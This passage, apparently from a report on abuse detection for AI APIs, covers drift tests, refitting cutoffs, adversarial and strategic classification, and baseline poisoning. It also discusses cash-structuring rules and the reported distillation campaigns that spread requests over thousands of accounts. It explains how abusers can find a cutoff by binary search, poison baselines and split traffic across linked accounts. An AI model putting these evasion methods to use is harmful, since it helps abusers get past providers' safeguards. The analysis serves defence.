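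A provider can also test for drift by checking whether recent data differs from older data by more than chance would explain. If it expects to flag ten of 1,000 accounts and flags 51, the change is clear without a formal test. For smaller changes, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) adapt statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine starts producing parts outside its normal range. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, they report that their test detects more real shifts than earlier methods when computing power is limited. Testing can reveal drift before errors increase. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that people working on card fraud mostly noticed drift only after their system's error rate had risen.

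Drift tests also raise false alarms. A daily test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will report a shift about 18 times a year when nothing has changed. With a very large sample, a test will also detect real differences that are too small to matter. A test without labels can't show whether a rise in traffic comes from agents or from abuse. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* stresses that such a test also finds nothing when the meaning of behaviour has changed but the behaviour looks the same.

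Separate baselines for different groups of customers work well when the groups are easy to identify. In the example where one account in ten adopts an agent, the provider must raise a single cutoff about 3.5-fold to flag 1 percent of all accounts again. The alarm then flags nearly 10 percent of the accounts with agents and almost none of the others, so about 98 percent of all false alarms fall on customers with agents. An abuser without an agent can also send about 3.5 times as many requests as before without setting off the alarm. With a separate cutoff for each group, the provider can flag 1 percent of both.

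Each group's cutoff is then fitted to a smaller sample, so it has more sampling error. A provider with 1,000 accounts would have only 100 for fitting the agent cutoff. Someone also has to decide which group each account belongs to. The cutoff for agents is ten times as high, so an abuser has a reason to look like a customer with an agent.

### Random samples that the provider lets pass

The most direct way to measure an alarm's errors is to leave a few flagged accounts alone and watch what they do next. Reviewing a random sample of bans shows only what the accounts did before the ban. A provider that flags 10,000 accounts might pick 200 of them at random to leave alone. If 20 of the 200 turn out to be abusive, the provider can estimate the alarm's precision at 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 15 percent.

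The drawback is the harm those 20 accounts do. With the earlier figures of $1,800 for a missed abuser and $200 for a wrongful suspension, the 20 abusers cost $36,000, but the provider also saves $36,000 by avoiding 180 wrongful suspensions. The two amounts cancel because 10 percent precision is the break-even point for suspending accounts. The net cost of the sample rises with the alarm's precision, and would be $160,000 if 100 of the 200 accounts were abusive.

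To find out what the alarm misses, the provider has to review a sample of accounts below the cutoff. This doesn't require it to hold off on any action, because it wouldn't have acted against these accounts anyway. But abuse below the cutoff is usually very rare, so a sample can easily miss it. If staff review 1,000 of 990,000 unflagged accounts and find nothing, the provider can say with 95 percent confidence only that it is missing fewer than about 3,000 abusive accounts. Reviews also intrude on customers' privacy, and staff can't review text the provider hasn't stored.

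Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff, where abuse is more likely, helps if the provider then weights the results. An account with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 accounts. The provider knows these chances because it set them. As long as every account has some chance of selection, this avoids the problem that made importance weighting fail in the card study.

Investigators may resist random reviews. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that requests to check payments just because the answer would be informative "would be ignored", since each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) still treats choosing which payments to check as part of how a fraud detector learns. A manager who wants random reviews probably has to set aside staff time for them.

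Letting flagged accounts through is unacceptable when the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose the alarm is meant to catch people trying to build biological weapons, and 20 of the 200 accounts let through belong to such people. The expected harm is $200,000 or $200 million, depending on which of the two earlier guesses about the chance of a $10 billion disaster is used. A provider that can't rule out the higher figure shouldn't run the experiment. The people at risk also haven't agreed to take part, and they can't be compensated if they die.

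An alarm whose accuracy nobody can measure may be needlessly blocking vaccine researchers, or may have stopped working. A provider can reduce these risks without giving anyone dangerous help. It can refuse the dangerous answer but leave the account open for other work, have an expert review every flagged case, or ask its own staff to pose as abusers. None of these fully replaces the random sample, because a test by staff shows only how the alarm handles abuse that the staff thought of. I think the provider should accept the remaining uncertainty in this case.

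### Refitting too slowly or too quickly

Refitting means recomputing a cutoff from newer data. If a provider refits too slowly, the cutoff lags behind legitimate changes in traffic, and if it refits too quickly, abuse starts to count as normal.

Suppose an alarm goes off when an account's requests in one day exceed three times its daily average over a past window. An account that has always sent 1,000 requests a day starts sending 5,000. The alarm goes off at first, but the average rises as the new days enter the window, and the alarm stops once 5,000 is no longer more than three times the average.

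| Window | Days on which the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 |
| 30 days | 5 |
| 90 days | 15 |

If the customer has just started using a coding agent, these are all false alarms, and the shortest window is best. If somebody has stolen the customer's API key, the shortest window gives the provider only two days to act before the thief's traffic counts as normal and the alarms stop. An abuser who understands this can also raise a baseline on purpose. The provider must use one window for both cases because the request counts look identical on the first day. Cloudflare's seven-day window for its recommended rate limits is at the short end, which is more reasonable for a limit that throttles traffic than for an alarm meant to catch stolen keys.

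A provider can partly solve this by freezing an account's baseline when the alarm goes off and adding traffic from later days only after a reviewer has cleared it. The stolen key then keeps setting off the alarm, but so does the legitimate customer's agent until someone reviews it, so the provider needs enough reviewers to keep up with the alarms.

Leaving out every flagged account causes a different problem. Suppose a provider suspends the top 1 percent of accounts each week and fits the next cutoff to those that remain, which creates a new top 1 percent to suspend. If nobody joins or changes their behaviour, the provider will have suspended 9.6 percent of its original accounts after ten weeks. With σ = 1, the tenth cutoff will be about 36 percent of the first. To prevent this, the provider has to put cleared accounts back into the data.

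### Claude's subscription limits

Anthropic's limits on Claude subscriptions, which are separate from its API limits, show how changes in both behaviour and computing capacity can alter a limit.

In a July 2025 email to subscribers, which a reader posted in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic repeated the estimate that the new weekly limits would affect less than 5 percent of users "based on current usage patterns". Anthropic cited "unprecedented growth" in Claude Code, people who shared accounts or resold access, and others who ran Claude around the clock. It said that both groups of users were affecting capacity for everyone, though only account sharing and reselling broke its rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) adds that Claude Opus 4 had a separate weekly limit, and that Anthropic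 expected subscribers to get 40 to 80 hours a week of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's estimate of 5 percent was for usage in mid-2025. The company had good reason to specify "current" usage, because coding agents were spreading. If usage was log-normal with σ = 1 and exactly 5 percent of subscribers were above the limit, doubling everyone's usage would have put about 17 percent above it.

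The limits changed several times in 2026.

| Date | Change | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic doubles Claude Code's five-hour limits and ends a peak-hours reduction for Pro and Max | New computing capacity |
| 13 May | Weekly limits in Claude Code go up by 50 percent for a limited time | A promotion |
| 14 September | The promotion ends, and standard weekly limits go up by 25 percent permanently | A warning in August that capacity might be tight |
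| 30 October | Reports say that verified Ultra subscribers no longer have a five-hour limit | A change to the paid plans |
| 10 November | Anthropic offers subscribers free resets of their usage | Faults that overcounted usage |

Anthropic credited the May increase in five-hour limits to its computing deals, including one with SpaceX for more than 300 megawatts of capacity. The increase had little to do with how subscribers behaved. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the SpaceX deal was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers.

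The weekly increase is harder to interpret because demand and capacity were both changing, and an outsider can't separate their effects. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) presents the increase as a temporary offer, and the company kept extending it. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that when Anthropic extended it again on 18 August, the company said it hoped to make the increase permanent but that strong demand might leave capacity tight.

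Reece (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that a permanent 25 percent increase in the standard limit would start on 14 September. If the old standard limit was 100, the limit fell from 150 during the promotion to 125 afterwards, a 17 percent cut for anyone used to the higher level. Reece called it "actually bad news."

In October, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that weekly allowances stayed the same and that newer accounts could still have the five-hour limit. The November resets came from a measurement error. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) says Anthropic had been deducting more usage than it should have for some subscribers. A subscriber could therefore have reached a limit with no change in behaviour or capacity. Anthropic didn't say how long the faults lasted or how many accounts they affected.

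A change in capacity can also change behaviour. When Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits, subscribers who had been stopping at the old limit could do more work, so their recorded usage would probably rise even if they wanted no more than before. Limits also affect when people use the service. Vonk writes that he schedules his heavy work for just after his weekly limit resets. A usage alarm fitted to subscribers' traffic in April would have needed refitting after Anthropic raised the limits in May, and again after it lowered them in September.

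## Users who adapt to a cutoff

A provider's own limit or alarm can cause a distribution shift, because customers who know about it may change their behaviour to stay below it. Suppose a provider starts flagging accounts that send more than 60 requests a minute, and a month later an unusual number of accounts send 58 or 59. Some belong to honest customers who slowed their programs down, and others to abusers who did the same.

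When users change their behavior to avoid a cutoff, refitting it leads them to adapt again. Refitting can catch up with changes that would have happened under any cutoff, such as the spread of coding agents. Past traffic gives little warning of how users will adapt, since nobody had a reason to avoid a cutoff that didn't exist yet. These adaptations also tend to happen just above the cutoff, where they do the most damage, because abusers there can escape by changing their usage only slightly.

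A provider can tell the two kinds of shift apart by announcing a cutoff of 60 to a random half of its customers and a cutoff of 80 to the rest. If accounts bunch up just below 60 in the first group and just below 80 in the second, the rule is the cause, because the spread of agents would affect both groups alike.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They pointed out that methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. In their model, the adversary gains something whenever a malicious item gets through, but loses something by altering it. The adversary looks for the alteration that fools the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes it only if the loss is less than the gain. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite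 an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product. The classifier can account for this behavior by estimating how likely it is that a spammer disguised some other message as the email it received.

Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages to compare an ordinary spam filter with one designed to account for spammers' changes to their messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the other filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate email. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other filter missed 164.

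The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, the adversary knows the filter, the filter's designer knows which alterations are possible, and the original training data is free of tampering. In practice, customers know a published rate limit but usually don't know an alarm's cutoff, and a provider rarely knows how much an abuser stands to gain. The model also assumes that only malicious users adapt, which is false for an API because honest customers adjust to limits all the time.

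A single count also gives a provider less information than the text of an email gives a spam filter. A disguised email still contains most of the original spam, but an abusive account that slows down to 59 requests a minute has the same count as an honest account that sends 59. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts send between 50 and 60 requests a minute, and 20 abusers slow down to the same range. If the provider lowers its cutoff to 50, it flags all 1,020 accounts with a precision of 2 percent, and the abusers can slow down again. The provider would usually do better to measure something other than request rate.

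In a further experiment, Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words typical of legitimate email until the filter learned to associate them with spam, dropped them until the filter no longer did, and then used them again.

### The number of tests needed to find a cutoff

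In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the adversary already knows the classifier. They asked how many tests an adversary would need to find a disguise that gets past the classifier while losing little of what it wants, if it could submit any item and see whether it was flagged. The adversary starts with one item that gets flagged and one that doesn't. It also knows which features the classifier measures and how much it would lose by changing each one. The classifier doesn't change during the tests.

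For a single count, the adversary can use a binary search, which halves the range of possible cutoffs with every test. If the cutoff lies somewhere in a range of width R, finding it to within δ takes about

log₂(R/δ)

tests. That is 14 tests for a whole number between 1 and 10,000, and 20 for one between 1 and a million. Widening the range a hundredfold adds only about seven tests, so a provider gains almost nothing by choosing an unexpected number.

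Lowd and Meek showed that combining several signals may not make a cutoff much harder to evade. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a cutoff, the adversary can estimate each weight with a separate search, so the number of tests grows polynomially with the number of signals. If the signals are yes-or-no features and all changes are equally difficult, the adversary can find a way to evade the classifier with at most twice as many changes as necessary. Some more complicated combinations of yes-or-no features would require an exponential number of tests.

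Lowd and Meek also tried their search method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, a successful search took a median of about 25,000 tests against one filter and 10,000 against the other. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17 percent more word changes than the minimum. A polynomial number of tests can therefore still be large, although Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to use as few tests as possible.

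A rate limit meets these assumptions almost perfectly, since the API immediately refuses requests over the limit and the provider often publishes the limit anyway. A usage alarm usually doesn't meet them. If an alarm takes a week to respond, 14 successive tests take 14 weeks, and the provider may have refitted the cutoff by then. If the score depends on a classifier's judgement of each request, the customer may not know what score a test received.

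The risk of losing accounts also limits how a user can search for the cutoff. About half the tests in a binary search are likely to land above the cutoff, so if the provider suspends an account each time, a user who runs 14 tests would lose about seven accounts. A user who can lose only one has to approach the cutoff from below in small steps, which could take thousands of tests. This gives a provider a reason to make accounts hard to replace, though this also burdens honest newcomers.

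A provider can also vary the cutoff at random. If it draws a new one between 50 and 70 requests a minute every day for each account, someone who sends 55 has a 25 percent chance of setting off the alarm on a given day, and a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten days. A single test then reveals little, and estimating the chance of an alarm at one level to within ten percentage points takes about 100 tests. But an abuser can still avoid the alarm by staying at 50 or below, and an honest customer who sends 55 is as likely to set it off as an abuser who does. Random cutoffs therefore make more sense for choosing accounts to review than for suspending them. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against noisy or frequently retrained classifiers.

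None of this stops an abuser who needs very little. An abuser who needs only a tenth of a plausible cutoff doesn't have to search for the exact number.

### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) propose a model in which honest people also adapt. Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

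The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule first, and Contestant then decides whether to change their features. Both know the cost of each change. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without too much cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will accept a cost of up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

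Hardt and colleagues found that Jury's best rule is simple if the costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. Jury can then use a single cutoff on the cost scale and shift it to allow for the expected response. Suppose every account that wants to send more than 100 requests a minute is abusive, every other account is honest, and each request per minute that a customer gives up costs k. Customers will give up as many as 2/k to avoid a flag, so the best published cutoff is

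c = 100 − 2/k.

If k = 0.1, customers will give up as many as 20 requests a minute to avoid the alarm, so the provider should publish a cutoff of 80. Customers who want between 80 and 100 slow down to 80. Those who want more than 100 would have to give up more than 20, so they don't slow down and they set off the alarm. The provider classifies everyone correctly, but some honest customers get up to 20 percent less than they want.

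The calculation stops working if abusers are more willing to slow down than honest customers. Suppose abusers will give up 50 requests a minute and honest customers only ten. To stop every abuser who wants more than 100, the provider has to set the cutoff at 50, which also flags honest customers who want more than 60. An API provider doesn't know how many requests each group will give up and would have to guess from how customers responded to earlier limits. But Hardt and colleagues found, on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, that their method beat a standard classifier even when they were somewhat wrong about how readily users would adapt.

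With more general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve. This is a problem for complicated classifiers, but a provider with one cutoff can calculate the result for every plausible value if it knows how customers would respond.

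The model also treats a change in features as a disguise. This is right for an abuser who makes harmful requests look harmless, but a customer who slows down from 120 requests a minute to 80 uses less capacity, which is the change a rate limit is supposed to cause. When the cutoff is used to detect harmful requests, an abuser who slows down is a partial success at best, because they send fewer harmful requests but become harder to find.

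### Refitting when users respond to the cutoff

Both game models require the designer to know how hard it is for people to adapt. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, instead studied what happens when a developer simply keeps retraining a model whose predictions affect the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest, and so makes default more likely. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly in assuming a smooth response rather than modelling what each person wants.

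For an alarm, let D(c) be the traffic that results when the provider uses cutoff c. Refitting means calculating

next cutoff = the best fit to D(current cutoff).

A cutoff is performatively stable if refitting it to the traffic that results from it gives the same number. Suppose a provider sends accounts to review when their usage exceeds the 99th percentile, and every increase of 10 in the cutoff raises that percentile by 5. If the next cutoff is 40 plus half the current one, a provider that starts at 60 will move to 70, 75 and 77.5, and approach 80. If every increase of 10 raised the percentile by 10 or more, the cutoff would never settle.

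Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the loss, which measures the model's errors, is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and if people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) expresses the last condition as a response that is small relative to the loss's curvature. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

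API cutoffs probably don't meet these conditions. A percentile minimises a piecewise linear loss, which isn't strongly convex, so the theorem can't guarantee that refitting will converge, although it did in the example. A single customer may also respond with a sudden jump. Across thousands of small customers, the jumps may average out, but where a few clients send most of the requests, as on the Alibaba service described earlier, their decisions could change the whole distribution.

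The model also assumes that the same cutoff always produces the same traffic. An API provider can't rely on this, because customers learn from experience and new products change what they want to do. A provider that returns to last year's cutoff therefore won't see the same traffic as before.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when people respond strongly to a model, a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. It also proves a stability guarantee for online algorithms, which keep updating as data arrives, without assuming anything about how people respond.

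A stable cutoff can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss after people have responded. Suppose every abuser has learned to stay below 80, so the alarm catches none of them. Refitting to the 99th percentile may still return 80 every week, and the provider could easily conclude from the steady cutoff and steady number of flags that the alarm was working. All stable models are close to optimal under conditions similar to those for convergence, but an alarm's error rates don't satisfy those conditions.

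### Contaminated baselines

An abuser may also try to change the cutoff itself by sending traffic that the provider will later use to fit it, which computer scientists call poisoning. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning of a detector that learns the main patterns in a network's normal traffic and flags deviations from them. They found that moderate amounts of poisoned data could substantially improve an attacker's chance of avoiding detection later.

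Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly a simpler detector can go wrong. It takes the average of past data and flags anything more than a distance r from it. The attacker's best strategy is to keep sending points at the edge of what the detector accepts, so that each one pulls the average a little further. If the detector started with n points and never forgets any, then after i attack points the average has moved by at most

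r × ln(1 + i/n).

A detector that keeps only n points can move by r × i/n, which grows much faster. The table shows the results of both formulas for n = 1,000.

| Distance the average moves | Attack points needed if the detector keeps all data | Attack points needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r | At least 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | At least 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | At least 147,413 | 5,000 |

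Keeping all past data is therefore much safer, but it makes the detector slow to adjust to honest customers, for the same reason a long refitting window does.

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share v, and honest traffic stays as it was, Kloft and Laskov show that the average moves by less than

r × v/(1 − v)

in expectation, however long the attack lasts. With v = 5 percent, that is about 0.05r, and with v = 50 percent it is r. They derived this bound on the artificial assumption that the detector always accepts honest points, which they drop later in their analysis. Their tests on real web traffic and attacks supported their bounds.

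This is a strong argument against an API provider relying only on individual baselines. One abuser usually supplies a tiny share of the data in a baseline pooled over many customers, but a customer supplies all the data in a baseline for their own account, so the second bound gives no protection there. Kloft and Laskov also suggest that a provider stop updating the detector when false alarms become too frequent, because a shifted average makes honest traffic look abnormal. A provider would not get this warning from a high-usage alarm on one account, since a higher cutoff produces fewer alarms.

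Robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual data, help in some cases. Rubinstein and colleagues built a robust version of their detector and found that poisoning had little effect on it. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) discuss this kind of attack again in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a chapter on evading such detectors. The median is a simpler example of a robust statistic. Suppose an account normally sends 1,000 requests a day but sends 10,000 a day for the last 30 days of a 90-day window. The mean rises to 4,000, while the median stays at 1,000. After 46 days at the higher rate, though, the median jumps to 10,000.

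Far fewer extreme values are needed to distort a high percentile than a median. If a provider sets its cutoff at the 991st of 1,000 values, ten coordinated accounts with very high usage can put the cutoff almost wherever they like. The provider can reduce this risk by reviewing the largest accounts before including them in the data.

Another defence is to keep a frozen reference period of traffic that staff have reviewed and that later activity can't alter. The provider compares every new cutoff with the one from that period and investigates large differences. The reference gets out of date, so staff have to approve a new one from time to time. Freezing it doesn't help if the traffic already contained abuse that the reviewers missed.

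A provider can also limit how far each refit may move the cutoff. A limit of 5 percent a week still lets the cutoff rise more than twelvefold in a year, so the provider also needs to limit the total change since the last review. Honest usage that doubles every ten weeks grows by about 7 percent a week, so it would exceed the weekly limit too. When that happens, a person should look at the traffic before the cutoff moves any further.

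### The $10,000 cash-reporting rule

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The number is public, so anyone can stay below it without testing to find it. The law doesn't rely on the cutoff alone. If it did, the theory so far suggests the rule would be nearly useless against criminals.

A bank must add up the cash deposits it knows were made by or for the same person on the same business day, and do the same for withdrawals. Two deposits of $6,000 therefore count as $12,000. The nearest equivalent for an API is to add up usage across linked accounts.

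The law also makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, even if the money comes from a legal source. This is known as structuring. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

Making evasion an offence adds a possible penalty to the calculation in Hardt and colleagues' model, where the only deterrent is the effort or expense of adapting. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from that theory. If someone gains $500 by avoiding a report and faces a $50,000 penalty, a 1 percent chance of getting caught cancels the expected gain. An API provider can't create a crime, but it can forbid deliberate evasion in its terms and suspend accounts for it. It then has to show that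 the customer meant to evade the rule, which is much harder than counting requests.

Finally, banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of at least $5,000, and they may report smaller ones voluntarily. A pattern of deposits just below $10,000 can itself be suspicious, so the $10,000 cutoff still provides some information about people who avoid it, as long as someone looks at the pattern.

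Honest people adapt too. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash may regularly deposit slightly less than that, and another may want to avoid paperwork. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on a sample of structuring investigations in which the IRS had seized money. In about nine out of ten cases where the inspector general could identify the source of the money, it was legal. The IRS had already changed its policy in 2014 to focus on money from illegal sources, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

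The sample shows that deliberate avoidance of a cutoff can be poor evidence of the harm the cutoff is meant to detect. A provider that suspended every customer just below its limit would make the same mistake of treating avoidance as evidence of harm, particularly as it tells customers to stay below the limit. Because investigators didn't choose their cases at random, the sample doesn't show that most people who structure transactions are honest. It also doesn't measure how much crime the rule deters.

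The Treasury bureau that collects cash reports received about 20.8 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, compared with 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. One reason there are so many cash reports is that the $10,000 cutoff dates from the early 1970s, when that amount was worth more than $70,000 in 2023 money. A cutoff set by rule can work less well over time because of ordinary changes such as inflation, as well as because people avoid it.

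### Publishing cutoffs or keeping them secret

A provider should publish its rate limits in full so that honest customers can design their programs around them. Keeping a limit secret would achieve little, since anyone can find it in a few tests, and it works even on customers who know it.

Deciding whether to publish a cutoff is harder for usage alarms than for rate limits. If a provider publishes a cutoff of 20 flagged requests a week, a careful abuser can stop at 20. If the provider keeps the number secret, a security firm doesn't know whether its ordinary work will make it lose access, and may avoid legitimate research to be safe. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the alarm is fair to customers.

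Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, though they allow that it may sometimes be necessary for good performance. Kloft and Laskov appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a security system should remain safe even if an attacker knows how it works. In cryptography, the system is public and only the key is secret. A cutoff is easy to change, like a key, but it is much easier to find. A modern key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, while an abuser can find a cutoff between 1 and 10,000 in as few as 14 tests. Secrecy can delay an abuser, especially when tests are slow and use up accounts, but the provider should expect the cutoff to become known eventually.

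When OpenAI emails a customer about high-risk requests before cutting off access to GPT-5, the warning gives an honest customer a chance to fix the problem but also lets an abuser know that the requests were detected. A warning is still worthwhile if a few more harmful requests would do little damage. If one more request could be catastrophic, the provider should block it first and explain afterwards.

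A reasonable compromise is for the provider to describe in general terms what an alarm measures, and to publish what happens to flagged accounts and how to appeal, but keep the exact cutoff private. The provider can also let customers with unusual but legitimate needs register in advance, much as banks can exempt some established businesses from cash reports. This gives a security firm, for example, the predictability it needs without the provider publishing the cutoff. Registration takes time and reveals information about the customer's work, so it will suit large firms better than independent researchers.

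## Abuse spread over many accounts

A token bucket lets one account send at most rT + b requests in a period of length T, where r is the refill rate and b is the burst capacity. Somebody who controls N accounts can therefore send up to

N(rT + b)

requests in the same period. With a limit of 50 requests a minute and a burst capacity of 50, 1,000 accounts can send about 72 million requests in a day. A limit per account caps a person's total use only if something else caps the number of accounts that person can hold.

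Usage alarms have the same weakness. If an alarm suspends any account with more than 20 flagged requests a week, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 20,000 flagged requests a week without losing an account. Q requests spread evenly over N accounts come to only Q/N per account, so an owner with enough accounts can keep each one far below the cutoff, where it looks like a light user. A cutoff low enough to catch these accounts would also catch most honest customers.

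### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training weaker models on its outputs. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude and doesn't offer it in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

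| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Anthropic's grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
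| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests across accounts to get more through, to keep working if one account fails, and to avoid detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made it harder to see that they belonged together.

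The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to models. When Anthropic banned one of a service's accounts, another took its place. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to that network.

Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It was suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

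Outsiders can't check Anthropic's accusations because it published totals and conclusions but no account-level records. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment. China's commerce ministry later said that similar accusations by US officials had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling a newer Claude model, outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

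The NSA, CISA and FBI support Anthropic's account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. But the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from American AI companies, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

### The traffic of an average account

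Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 each. An account limited to 50 requests a minute could make that many in under 14 minutes. Anthropic didn't publish how long the campaigns lasted or how the exchanges were distributed among the accounts, so this calculation is only an illustration. The distribution was probably uneven. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. At 50 a minute, 3,400 exchanges would still take only 68 minutes.

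Anthropic has since published durations for some other campaigns. Two of the rows below concern Alibaba. The first of these uses figures from a letter Anthropic sent to US senators in June, as reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The other rows come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column is simple division.

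| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
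| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |

Zhipu operates abroad as Z.ai, and its row assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter.

The largest average in the table, 860 requests per account per day, is about 1 percent of what a limit of 50 requests a minute allows. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, which a person could easily type by hand, so no cutoff on requests per account could separate them from ordinary customers.

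The limit on request rate probably wasn't the main reason for using so many accounts. At 50 requests a minute each, 42 accounts could have sent all the requests that Anthropic counted on Alibaba's busiest day, but the campaign used more than 3,500. With only 42 accounts, it would soon have reached its token limits or monthly spending caps, and a few dozen bans would have ended it.

Smaller operators also use several accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers software that repackages free access to AI products as an API for other programs. It identifies 513 open-source projects of this type, 93 percent created in 2026, with 1,588 separate routes to 64 AI services. The software could select or rotate accounts on 304 of the routes (19.1 percent). These figures describe what the software can do and don't measure how many people use it or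 how much traffic they send.

### How a provider links accounts

To find abuse spread over many accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts the same party controls. Anthropic says it has tools for detecting coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it hasn't published how they work.

1. For each account, record details such as the payment card, network addresses, times of activity and a summary of what the prompts are about.
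2. Compare accounts in pairs and give each pair a similarity score. A rare match counts for more than a common one, so two accounts that use the same card score higher than two on the same mobile network.
3. Join every pair whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. The result is a graph, with accounts as points and links as lines.
4. Divide the graph into clusters of connected accounts.
5. Give each cluster a score, such as its total number of flagged requests, and compare it with a second cutoff.

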